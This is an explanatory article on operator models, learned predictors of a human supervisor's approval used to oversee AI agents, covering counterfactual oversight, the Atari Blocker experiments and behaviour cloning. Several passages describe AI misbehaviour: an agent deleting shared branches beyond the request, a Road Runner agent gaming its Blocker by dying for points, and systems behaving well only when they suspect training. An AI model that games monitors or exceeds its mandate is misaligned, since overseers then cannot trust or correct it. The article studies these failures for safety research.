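# Operator models: predicting and imitating a human supervisor's choices in AI oversight

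## What an operator model is

An operator model is a learned predictor of what one particular human supervisor would do, approve or forbid. The supervisor, or operator, is the person who is responsible for an AI system's actions and whose judgement should govern them. Operator models are needed for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task through a long series of steps, such as running commands, editing files and sending data over a network. A busy agent takes more steps in an hour than a person can carefully review. If a model predicts the operator's judgement well enough, the agent can act on the prediction most of the time instead of asking the operator.

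Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, shows the problem in daily use. By default, it asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a 2026 engineering article from Anthropic, reports that users accept 93% of these requests and stop paying close attention as the requests pile up, a decline known as approval fatigue. The 93% figure does not by itself show how many approvals were careless, since much of what an agent proposes is presumably harmless. Users could already turn the requests off or run the agent in a sandbox, which is an isolated environment. But a sandbox needs new configuration for each added capability, and it is no longer isolated once a task requires network access. Anthropic has added a mode in which a model approves or denies the requests in the user's place.

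Careful review takes even longer. In *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), Christiano, who worked on the problem as a doctoral student at Berkeley, said that a person might need several hours to do a good evaluation of a decision the machine made in one second.

A case from Anthropic's log of its agents' mistakes illustrates what a model of the operator would have to get right. A user typed "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code; programmers keep some on their own machines and others on a shared server, where colleagues may be using them. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out the old-looking ones by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them all. Anthropic would now have its model block that command, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches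 on their own machine.

### Act, verdict and endorsement

A model of this user could predict any of three things. Below, *s* stands for the situation (the request, the state of the branches, and who has been working on them) and *a* stands for an action, here the deletion on the server.

The **act** is what the operator would do at the keyboard. π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the operator, acting alone in situation *s*, would do *a*. An operator tidying up by hand would probably list the branches on their own machine and delete the ones they recognised as finished, so π is low for a mass deletion on the server.

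The **verdict** is what the operator would answer if the agent asked now, under ordinary conditions, with the usual approval prompt on the screen and other work waiting. The function *v*(*s*, *a*) gives the probability that the operator would say yes. After an afternoon of harmless requests, *v* may be high for almost anything that looks like part of the job.

The **endorsement** is the judgment the operator would make with the relevant facts and time to think, and *e*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that this judgment is yes. If one of the facts is that a colleague has a week of unfinished work on one of those branches, *e* is close to zero.

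Suppose, for illustration, that π = 0.02, *v* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.1 for the deletion. An imitator, a system that does what its operator model predicts the operator would do, leaves the server alone. An approval model trained on this user's past verdicts allows the deletion, and it predicts the user correctly, since the user would have clicked yes nine times in ten. More of the same data would only raise the model's confidence in that answer. A model that always answered yes would match 93% of the verdicts Anthropic reports, which is one reason to be wary of judging a model by its agreement with recorded approvals.

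A supervisor's quick verdict can also be stricter than the one they would endorse. Christiano's example, in Kumar's profile, is a phone that interrupts its owner during a call to announce a calendar event. Asked on the spot, the owner may be annoyed and say that the phone should have kept quiet, even though the interruption was necessary to keep the day on track. So a developer can't fix a verdict model just by making it more cautious in every case.

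Missing facts can make a supervisor's approval unreliable, just as inattention can. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that writes novels and a human who rates them. Even if the system is much less intelligent than the human, it may plagiarise without the human noticing, because copying a book and disguising it is easier than detecting the copy. The human reads attentively and sincerely approves of the novel, but would reject it if someone laid the two books side by side.

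The values of π for everything the operator might do in a situation add up to one, so the more likely one act is, the less probability is left for the others. The probabilities of verdicts and endorsements don't have to add up to one, because the operator might say yes whether the proposal is to delete a branch, archive it or leave it where it is. A low π is therefore weak evidence of disapproval. An operator might never think of a clever way to find abandoned branches but be delighted to approve one.

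A system that imitates the operator is limited to what the operator would come up with. One that seeks the operator's approval can propose things the operator couldn't have devised, as long as the operator can recognise them as good. In chess, such a system plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may differ from the moves that are actually good. Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, published on the website Arbital, says that the system's performance is limited by the abilities of the agent or the overseer, whichever is less able. However, the overseer he had in mind could think for far longer than any real one and use computers and assistants.

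### Learning from a record of behaviour

In machine learning, a policy is a mapping from situations to actions or, more generally, to a probability for each action. The function π above is the operator's own policy. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce such a policy from examples of someone's behaviour, called the training data. In the simplest set-up, each example pairs a situation with what the person did in it. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the examples, and the developers hope that the fit will carry over to situations outside the training data.

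Christiano (2016) argued in *How common is imitation?* that imitation is a dominant way of training AI systems, even though only a small minority of researchers call their work imitation learning. An object-recognition system copies the people who labelled its pictures, a translation system copies translators, and a transcription system copies transcribers. On this view, an operator model can be trained with ordinary techniques, and it differs from these systems in that it copies judgements about whether an AI system may act.

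The three targets need different records. For acts, a developer can use a log of the commands the operator has typed. For verdicts, a developer can use the log of past requests and answers, which a product that often asks permission produces in normal use. Normal use doesn't record endorsements, so someone has to arrange for the considered judgement to be made. Christiano sketched for Kumar how this might work with the phone. If the phone cannot determine whether the interruption was right, it sends a transcript to an evaluator at the manufacturer, who studies it, asks the owner how the interruption felt, and decides whether phones should behave like that. This is expensive, and it still yields one person's reconstruction of what another would think. Developers therefore have the least data on endorsements, the target that matters most for safety.

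Even a large record can leave it unclear which feature of the examples matters. Taylor and colleagues retell an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did remarkably well, but the researchers then noticed that every Soviet tank had stood in sunshine and every American tank under cloud, and that the network had learned to tell them apart by brightness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them a similar story from his own laboratory, where a classifier identified insects on microscope slides with surprising accuracy. It was using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day the staff made them.

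The branch example has the same structure. A log might contain two hundred approved deletions, all of branches on the user's own machine. "This user approves of deleting old branches" and "this user approves of deleting old branches on their own machine" both fit every entry, but they give opposite answers about deleting old branches on the server. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on.

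Taylor and colleagues describe a worse version of the problem, in which the system's own behaviour changes the cases it later receives. In their retelling, the Soviets learn of the classifier and start disguising their tanks. The same thing can happen to an approval model without anyone being hostile. When Anthropic's model blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer path, so the refusal helps produce the next action the model has to judge.

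### Rules, values and simulated pilots

An operator model differs from a written list of rules, although the two often work together. Claude Code has a fixed list of tools that it may always use, such as those for reading files, and for these a list takes less computation and is more predictable than any model. Rules for deleting branches are harder to write. "Never delete anything on the server" blocks a user who has named a branch there and asked for its removal, while "allow all branch commands" would let the agent delete branches the user wanted to keep. Christiano gives a trading example in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. A reasonable-sounding rule to buy any asset whose expected price is higher tomorrow fails when the asset is frozen, or when the purchase is illegal or politically embarrassing. A good predictor of the operator would notice conditions the operator would have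 objected to, including ones that nobody thought of when writing the rules.

Anthropic's approval model sits somewhere between the two. It is a general-purpose language model that uses written criteria to interpret what the user authorised, and it isn't trained on the individual user's record. Its instructions treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This is much stricter than users are on average, and the model isn't meant to reproduce their 93% approval rate.

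An operator model covers one person's judgement of the action at hand. A model of human values in general would be much larger, because it would have to represent what is good for people, or what they want from the world as a whole. A system could then work towards that. In a post on Arbital about what he called act-based agents, Christiano used a chess move to illustrate the range from narrow to broad preferences. A player can have preferences about the move itself (castling looks best), the game (I want to win), its consequences (I want people to respect my research team), and life at large. He favoured systems that stay near the narrow end, because even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they would not approve of an agent killing them. The drawback is that such systems have only as much foresight as their user.

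How firmly this line holds is disputed. According to Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2016 agenda, objected that a predictor of human choices might still generalise by way of values. It could learn a rule like "the human approves of whatever maximises expected utility", apply a slightly wrong notion of utility, and predict that the human would approve of a catastrophe. Christiano replied that this would plainly be a bad prediction, and that everything depends on how hard it is for the predictor to detect that. The reply seems fair for the extreme case. But approving the deletion of a colleague's branch is much less obviously out of character, so a mistaken general theory of the user could go uncorrected for a long time in cases like that.

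Engineers who study human performance also use "operator model" to mean a simulation of a person's attention, workload and reaction times. *Modeling Operator Performance through Task-Oriented Machine Learning* (Vandrovec, Lutz and colleagues, 2017) describes one for the US Navy's Triton surveillance drone. It reproduces, with realistic delays, how a remote pilot detects another aircraft on the display, judges the threat, decides on a manoeuvre and commands it. The Navy can then run many simulated encounters as evidence for safety certification. An earlier version, which consisted of if-then rules for what a pilot should do, overstated safety, so the team trained the new model on how pilots had behaved in live exercises.

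For that purpose, the model should include lapses of attention, because a simulated pilot that never missed an aircraft would be useless. An approval model, unlike the simulated pilot, is asked for permission, so it should protect against its operator's lapses rather than reproduce them. The Navy team also had a shortage of rare cases. Their trials yielded only seven near misses, too few to train on, so they used rules from experts for that part of the threat evaluation.

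### Where the idea came from

The use of operator models to direct AI systems dates to the mid-2010s, and Christiano's writing is the main source. His approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In one formulation, the overseer understands the situation and has a few hours to settle on an answer. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a post from November 2015, defines the target as how good "the human operator" would consider an action "upon reflection". These early versions targeted the overseer's endorsement, expressed as a rating rather than a yes or no.

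In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, opened what its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes as the first peer-reviewed grants programme for AI safety. The programme recommended Christiano for a $50,000 grant. His project summary, which the institute republished on its website as *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), describes two unattractive options: a human makes every decision, at growing expense, or a system pursues a possibly mistaken goal without oversight. As a middle course, Christiano proposed that the system do "what a human operator would have done if they had been involved". He identified two problems to solve: preventing harm when the system mispredicts the operator, and enabling the operator to give meaningful oversight in domains too complex for unaided reasoning. One of his posts from this period describes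 a scheme that consults the real operator on a small random sample of decisions and relies on predictions for all of them. Another, *Mimicry and meeting halfway* on Arbital, discusses training a system to copy a person and acknowledges the institute's funding.

Taylor and colleagues discussed the idea in 2016 under the name "robust human imitation". They began with systems that consult a human whenever their training data leave the right action unclear, and asked what would happen if consulting a human became the whole objective. The system would then aim to do what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think. They argued that if a system optimised this objective correctly, the outcome would be no worse than if the trusted human had had the system's capabilities. They also warned that a careless formalisation might reward a system for operating on the human's brain to find out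 what they would have done. For hard tasks, such as designing a new jet engine, imitation might require a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to build than a system that does the engineering directly.

Their target combines two of the quantities above. It is an act, as in π, but under the conditions of *e*. In their formal version of the problem, the training data are just a large collection of questions with the answers that a particular human has previously given. The human need not have thought for long about any of them. A system that matched the collection perfectly would have learned how this person answers questions, but it would meet the stated target only to the extent that those answers were already well considered.

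## Predicting the operator's verdict instead of asking for it

An operator has time to consider only a few decisions carefully. Christiano's scheme works within that limit by consulting the operator on a small random sample of decisions and acting on predictions throughout. He called it the human in the counterfactual loop. In his post on Arbital, he compared it with three familiar arrangements, in which a system runs unsupervised, does what a human tells it to, or acts while a human watches and overrides it when necessary. He had in mind systems that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or fight wars.

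### The biased coin

Suppose a trading system is considering whether to buy a block of shares.

1. The system flips a biased coin that lands heads with a small probability. In Christiano's example this is 0.001%, or one time in 100,000.
2. If the coin lands heads, the system sends the operator the decision and its context. The operator answers in their own time, possibly long after the decision.
3. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the system predicts what the operator would eventually say if it had landed heads.
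4. The system acts on the predicted answer as if the operator had given it.

The operator's real answers then serve as training data for later predictions, so a consultation doesn't protect against a mistake in the decision it concerns. If the operator concludes a week later that the purchase was illegal, the firm will already own the shares.

Because the scheme asks for very few judgements and nothing has to wait for them, the operator can spend minutes or hours on each. One person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day. A committee or, in the extreme case, a whole electorate could also do the job. The scheme therefore trains its predictor on something close to the operator's endorsement *e*, whereas an approval prompt would collect the hurried verdict *v*.

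A strong enough predictor might not need the consultations. Its designers could have it predict what Bob would say if they had trained him to oversee the system, without actually training him. Christiano conservatively assumed that real consultations are necessary, because they give the predictor a concrete event to predict. They also supply data and keep the operator in practice.

### Why the sample has to be unpredictable

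A model trained on examples collected in advance is vulnerable to distribution shift, as with the log that contained only deletions on the user's own machine. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposed instead labeling a random subset of the live cases, chosen only after the system has made its decisions.

The coin is independent of everything about the case, so before any retraining

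P(error | heads) = P(error | tails).

If the system can't tell which decisions the operator will review, it can't do well on those alone. A misleading cue, like the sunshine in the tank photographs, also can't be present in the reviewed cases and systematically absent from the rest. If 5% of an agent's deletions are on the shared server, then on average 5% of the reviewed deletions are too. Because the sampling never stops, new kinds of case enter the training data as they appear in the agent's work. Christiano doubted that anyone would need a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose the cases, but one is available for extreme situations.

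The operator also has to answer without seeing the prediction. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post on the same idea, explains that a prediction that can influence the answer may make itself come true. A commenter there pointed out that if several firms run such predictors and each hides only its own output, the other firms' outputs can still influence the operators. The predictors could then learn from one another's effects and make manipulative predictions. The commenter's example was the stock market, where a forecast that everyone believes can move the price.

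### Ten consultations in a million decisions

At a rate of 0.001%, a million decisions yield about 10 consultations. Suppose that 10 of the million decisions are disastrous and that the predictor wrongly expects the operator to approve all 10. The chance that the operator reviews at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000. In nearly every such run the operator reviews a handful of unremarkable decisions and the system carries out ten disasters.

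This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which concerns average error. Averaged over many runs, disasters make up the same share of reviewed decisions as of all decisions, 10 per million, and a sample of ten gives almost no information about an event that rare. Even if the prediction is right in all ten reviewed cases, the true error rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, since a predictor that is wrong 26% of the time still gets ten in a row right about once in twenty tries. Showing that disasters occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 decisions would take roughly 300,000 reviews without a disaster.

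Whether this matters depends on how much harm one bad decision can do. Christiano's 2021 post *Low stakes alignment* describes a setting where average performance is enough because the payoff from any single action is small. When the work changes, the system may behave poorly until retraining on the new cases corrects it, but the total harm is small. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on the same reasoning. It argues that continuous training can keep the proportion of misaligned outputs below a bound, and limits the argument to settings where a few mistakes are acceptable. Deleting a branch fits that description if there is a backup, but may not if it is the only copy.

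One reply to the calculation is that a good predictor can foresee the operator's objection to disasters without having seen any. In Christiano's example, someone says "Please be careful with those boxes", and a listener expects them to object to any plan that involves dropping the boxes, without needing many examples of people doing so. This is a good reply, and it is stronger for language models, which learn from a great deal of human writing, than for the systems of 2015. But it relies on the predictor's general knowledge of people, and the random sample can't confirm that this knowledge extends to the rare cases because it almost never includes one.

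The developers could also flip a less biased coin. The table keeps the assumption of 10 disasters in a million decisions.

| Share of decisions reviewed | Consultations | Chance of reviewing at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 65% |
| 26% | 260,000 | 95% |

If each consultation takes an hour of careful thought, 10,000 of them would occupy one person for about five working years and give a one-in-ten chance of seeing a disaster. Frequent sampling soon leaves the operator too little time to answer carefully.

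Focusing on decisions that are probably dangerous reduces the number of consultations needed to catch a disaster. Suppose a simple rule flags 10,000 of the million decisions as risky, and 8 of the 10 disasters are among them. Reviewing a random 5% of the flagged decisions takes 500 consultations and has a 34% chance of including at least one disaster. The same 500 consultations spread over all million decisions would have a 0.5% chance. The coin is still unpredictable within the flagged group, so the guarantee holds there. The two disasters outside the group would almost certainly be missed.

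*Online learning 2 bandit learning with catastrophes*, a post that develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gives this a mathematical form. A learner has to choose among *K* candidate policies and tolerates a catastrophe with probability at most about τ. With ordinary random sampling, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to

*K* (*b* + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ) / ε²,

where *b* is the largest possible reward, ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing that target. If τ is one in 100,000, the squared term alone is about ten billion. Now let the learner also sample from a guess about which situations are dangerous, and suppose the guess never understates the share of the risk in any situation by more than a factor of *a*. The term 1/τ then becomes *a*(ε + *b*), and the rarity of the catastrophe drops out of the formula. A commenter suspected that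 the square was an artefact of the method and that the true cost of ordinary sampling grows only linearly with 1/τ, which would shrink the saving but leave the conclusion standing. The harder problem is the guess, which has to contain some truth for every policy and every situation. The post concedes that this may be very difficult to achieve.

The search for hard cases can also start before the system makes real decisions. In *Learning with catastrophes*, from May 2016, Christiano defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once. He proposed having an adversary invent situations in which the system would cause one, and adding each success to the training data. He thought the approach had serious problems and couldn't work on its own. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) tried a version in which people, helped by a software tool,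 searched for failures in a classifier meant to keep descriptions of injuries out of generated text. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists what such a search can miss: users may try inputs that the testers never considered, attackers may search harder than the testers did, and an intelligent system may behave well whenever it suspects it is in training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the centre's work on methods that would estimate the frequency of rare failures from a model's internal workings, without sampling its behaviour.

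Sampling decisions for review unpredictably partly deals with a system that behaves well only in training, because the system cannot recognise any live decision as exempt from review. This protection fails when a single action can do irreversible harm, because a 0.001% chance of review a week later would not deter the system from taking it. In the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler argued that a system could perform perfectly on a perfect training signal and still fail catastrophically once, if a small number of its actions could do such harm.

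### Prediction errors and human errors

Christiano claimed that, with a strong predictor, any failure of the system is either a failure of the predictor or a failure that would also have occurred with human oversight. This is nearly true by definition, because if the system treats predicted answers exactly as it would treat real ones, a correct prediction leads to the same action as the operator's own answer would have.

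But "human oversight" here means one answer about one decision from someone who may not have followed the others. Suppose the trading system makes ten thousand decisions, each to buy a few shares in the same company. The operator would approve any one purchase if asked, and the system predicts this correctly every time. The firm ends up with a stake large enough to create legal duties it never planned for. A person who had actually approved all ten thousand purchases would probably have noticed. The designers can prevent this by including the history in the context they give the operator, or by asking about the whole plan. So the claim holds only if they have chosen the right unit of decision and supplied the right context.

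The claim also leaves open how common prediction errors are. Christiano added that a system with a weak predictor may make errors a human would catch, but its failures won't come from having different preferences from the human's. But a predictor that always predicts approval for one kind of harmful deletion leads to the same behaviour as a system with a preference for those deletions. Its errors may also be more dangerous than a person's. A tired human makes scattered mistakes, whereas a predictor with one wrong rule repeats the mistake wherever the rule applies, and an agent that learns by trial and error can come to exploit it.

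An operator model would share some of the human's failures. More time helps a hurried operator, but not one who can't detect the problem at all, like the reader of the plagiarised novel. Christiano similarly argued in *Learning with catastrophes* that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge, so the judge should be an AI-assisted human who is more competent than the system being trained.

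The scheme also does nothing to make a system submit to it. Christiano acknowledged that all oversight requires the overseen system to "go along with it". He considered the predictor a minor addition to existing points of failure, such as the communication channel or the human's understanding of the situation.

### A test against the hurried human

In practice, a system that doesn't predict the operator's careful answer often has to rely on a hurried one. Christiano proposed testing such cases by recording the context of a decision, having people deliberate about it at length, and seeing whether the machine or a human better predicts their conclusion. For a decision made in haste, the human competitor is the operator answering on the spot, so the test is whether the model's prediction is closer to *e* than the operator's own *v* is. If it is, Christiano argued, the objection to automating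 the decision becomes substantially weaker. He applied this even to autonomous weapons. He thought a weapon that passed the test would answer the most common concerns about human rights violations, although he worried more that such weapons would make killing cheap.

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) is the nearest attempt at the test. More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgements on two tasks. They decided which of two quantities is larger, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and judged whether a politician's statement is true, with web searches allowed. For the quantities, each person gave a probability after 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and could revise it again during the three minutes after that. The periods for the political statements were longer, with six minutes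 in the last one.

The algorithms then predicted the slow answers and were scored by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and actual probabilities, so lower is better. Always guessing 50% scored 0.138 on the quantities and 0.137 on the political statements. The best algorithm scored 0.098 and 0.123. It used other people's answers to the same question and ignored the question's wording and the person's identity, so it hardly modeled the individual. A "clairvoyant" predictor that always gave the true answer with full confidence scored 0.216 and 0.242, worse than guessing 50%, because people are often unsure or wrong.

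One result is encouraging for anyone who can collect only a few careful judgements. When the researchers hid 97% of the slow answers in the training data and left the quick ones, one standard algorithm's error on the quantities rose only from 0.102 to 0.112. However, Evans and colleagues warned that their dataset had serious limitations. Slow answers differed less from fast ones than they had hoped, which makes quick answers look like a better substitute than they would be for harder questions. They couldn't separate differences between people from noise, and each task had fewer than 2,500 questions. They also didn't compare the algorithms with a person's own quick answer, a comparison that Christiano's test requires. Today's language models can read such questions far better than the 2018 algorithms could, so the error figures are out of date, but the advice to choose tasks where extra thought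 changes the answer and to collect many judgements from each person still applies.

### Trial without Error

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), written under the same grant, reported the first substantial experiment on replacing a supervisor with a learned copy. It used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Such an agent normally learns that an action is terrible by taking it. The researchers wanted an agent that learns a task without ever taking a catastrophic action, which they defined as one the human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training.

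The experiments used three Atari video games, each with an outcome defined as catastrophic. The agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shoot its own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, or lose a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. The overseer could prevent each of these at the last moment and needed no skill at the game. Losing a point in *Pong* would have been much harder to prevent, since the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier.

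A new agent began playing a slowed-down game while a human, one of two researchers, watched every frame for about four and a half hours. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the human substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The software recorded each situation, the proposed action, and whether the human blocked it. The researchers then paused the game and trained an image-recognition network, the Blocker, to reproduce the human's decisions. They set its threshold low to try to avoid missing any catastrophic actions, accepting some unnecessary blocks. The Blocker then replaced the human and supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed.

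With no oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the Blocker overseeing them, they caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. The *Pong* Blocker also worked on agents it had never supervised, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

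For comparison, the researchers gave other agents the penalties without the blocking. These agents kept causing catastrophes at a low rate, even when the penalty was far larger than any reward they could get. In *Pong*, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network tends to lose what it learned about situations it no longer encounters. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. An operator model used in this way therefore has to stay in place after the agent is trained.

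### Why Road Runner failed

In *Road Runner*, a coyote chases the player's character. An agent can score more by dying at the right moment on the first level, because it then repeats part of that level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The first Blocker the researchers describe prevented the usual version of this trick, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent found another version, in which it ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. The Blocker's training data presumably contained nothing like this, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

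Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as randomly searching for inputs that the Blocker misjudges. The agent earned points for every death the Blocker missed, so its learning drew it towards the Blocker's errors and made the search effective. This distribution shift is harsher than an incidental one, such as a change of weather in pictures of tanks.

To repair the Blocker, the researchers looked through the 20,000 frames of training data, spent only 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Some of the human's recorded verdicts had been wrong by the human's own standards, and a Blocker that imitated them faithfully would have been wrong too. In *Road Runner* and *Space Invaders*, the researchers found bad labels partly by examining frames where the Blocker disagreed with the human. Even when nobody trusts an operator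 model to decide, the operator can use its disagreements to find verdicts to reconsider.

The human watched everything at first and nothing afterwards, rather than reviewing frames at random throughout as in Christiano's scheme, so all the labels came from the agent's clumsy early play. A continuing random sample would probably have exposed the trick. At 0.002 deaths per frame, reviewing one frame in a thousand turns up a fatal one about every 500,000 frames. At 0.8 seconds a frame, the average in *Pong*, this takes the reviewer about 13 minutes per million frames. At Christiano's rate of 0.001%, the first fatal frame would turn up after about 50 million. Random review works well against a failure that an agent repeats thousands of times, but it would not have prevented the first death.

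### The cost in human time

Labelling took much less time than full supervision would have. In a conference abstract on the same work, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) report that labelling about 40,000 frames of *Space Invaders* took 4 hours, and they estimate that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. At the same labelling rate, 5 million frames would take 500 hours, so the time saved may be larger than they claimed, unless the two frame counts use different units.

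For harder tasks the 2017 paper gives a formula for the human's time:

*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*.

Here *t* is the time to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and *N* is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In *Pong* these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which multiply to a little over four hours. ρ was low because an untrained agent constantly enters the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Teaching the Blocker this one very simple rule would have taken 110 days of uninterrupted labelling if the agent had been that careful from the start.

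The rare-disaster problem also increases the human labour required, because the better an agent behaves, the longer a human has to watch before seeing enough bad actions to train the agent's supervisor. *Montezuma's Revenge*, an exploration game in which the agent might walk off a ledge in any of many rooms, would require even more labour. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms, and the researchers estimated that this would take a year or more of the human's time. They concluded that their implementation would not scale. Their suggested remedies included agents that seek out catastrophes early, overseers who explain why an action is bad, and calling the human back only when the agent nears unfamiliar territory.

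### The 2019 variant

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce the human labour by giving the agent a model of its environment. A neural network learned to predict the next state and reward. A controller tested random action sequences in that model and took the first action of the best one. They then used the successful runs to initialise a conventional reinforcement learner. A human blocked unsafe actions for at most the first 1,000 steps, and then a learned blocker took over.

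The tests used a small four-by-four grid with fire to avoid and *Island Navigation*, another small environment, where the agent must stay out of the water. The counts below are of catastrophes during training.

| Agent | 4×4 grid | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional learner | 162 | 188 |
| Conventional learner with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Model-based hybrid | 49 | 100 |
| Model-based hybrid with blocker | 7 | 22 |

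On the island, the blocker alone prevented few catastrophes, and the hybrid without a blocker did better than the conventional learner with one. Much of the improvement therefore came from the agent proposing fewer bad actions.

Prakash and colleagues also say that data from the model-based phase trained a better blocker, with higher average recall (the share of bad actions it catches). Their figures don't support this. Over four sizes of training set, recall averaged 98% for their blocker and 98.5% for the conventional one. Accuracy did improve, by about 19 percentage points, because the new blocker stopped fewer harmless actions. After 1,000 steps of human data, the new blocker caught every bad action in a held-out test on the island, but the hybrid agent with a blocker trained to that point still had 22 catastrophes there. The researchers note that a blocker is hardest to get right in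 states the agent has never encountered, and a held-out test drawn from earlier experience reveals least about how it will perform in those states.

### Later work on interventions

Robotics researchers now regularly use human takeovers as training data. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews several of these systems. One of them, RLIF, assigns a negative reward when a human intervenes, without assuming that what the human did next was nearly optimal. This separates the operator's objection from the operator's alternative, which the Atari experiments recorded together. The distinction is useful because an operator may be much better at objecting than at choosing what to do instead. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends keeping separate records of takeovers that prevent harm, corrections that serve as examples, audits and approvals. It also compares letting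 the operator decide when to intervene with letting a learned model decide, and finds that neither has been shown to detect every unsafe state.

Interventions on language-model agents are more often corrections than rescues. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) trains models to predict when users will step in while an agent navigates websites, with separate versions for groups of users who have different styles of collaboration. Users intervened at about one step in eight, so a model that always predicted no intervention would be right about seven times in eight. Agreement with the record is therefore as poor a measure here as it is for approval prompts. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) uses a fixed set of rules as the overseer instead of a human, and tests whether this overseer had to intervene less after the researchers modified the agent. People checked the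 rules' verdicts blind. Much of what the overseer corrected was harmless but annoying. On 82–93% of unambiguous requests, for example, the agents asked a question that the context had already answered.

*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trains an overseer for coding agents from hindsight instead of imitating the operator's blocks. The training labels depend on what happened after each decision and on whether stepping in would have helped to complete the task. The overseer can send the agent back to revise its plan or pause it to request information or authorisation from a human. Labelling in hindsight avoids the hasty verdicts that spoiled the *Road Runner* labels, but it replaces the operator's judgement with success at the task. For example, deleting every old branch on the server completes a request to clean up old branches, so it would count as a success unless the evidence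 included the effect on the colleague whose work was on one of them.

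## Training a system to copy the operator

The Blocker in the Atari experiments only had to copy the operator's yes-or-no decisions. An imitator may have to produce a command, a page of text or a long series of steps as the operator would, so it can go slightly wrong in many more ways. Training methods differ in how they measure the gap between the imitator's output and the operator's, and each measure misses different errors.

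### Fitting the recorded choices

The most direct method adjusts the model until the operator's recorded choices are as probable as possible. Let *q*(*a* | *s*) be the probability that the copy gives to action *a* in situation *s*. Given *n* recorded choices, maximum likelihood training looks for the model with the highest average log-probability,

(1/*n*) Σ ln *q*(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*).

If a user faced with an untidy set of branches deleted them eight times and archived them twice, the best copy gives deletion a probability of 0.8 and archiving 0.2. Training a system to copy a person's recorded choices is called behaviour cloning. Language models learn from text in the same way, by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues treat this as a special case of behaviour cloning in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction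 Barrier* (2025).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions *P* and *Q* over the same outcomes *x*,

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. If the copy gave deletion and archiving 0.5 each, the divergence from the operator to the copy would be 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The order matters because the sum weights each outcome by its probability under *P*. With plenty of data, maximising likelihood amounts to minimising KL(operator ‖ copy), which is infinite if the operator sometimes does something that the copy never does. If the copy sometimes does something that the operator never does, the divergence rises only because the copy has less probability left for the operator's actual choices.

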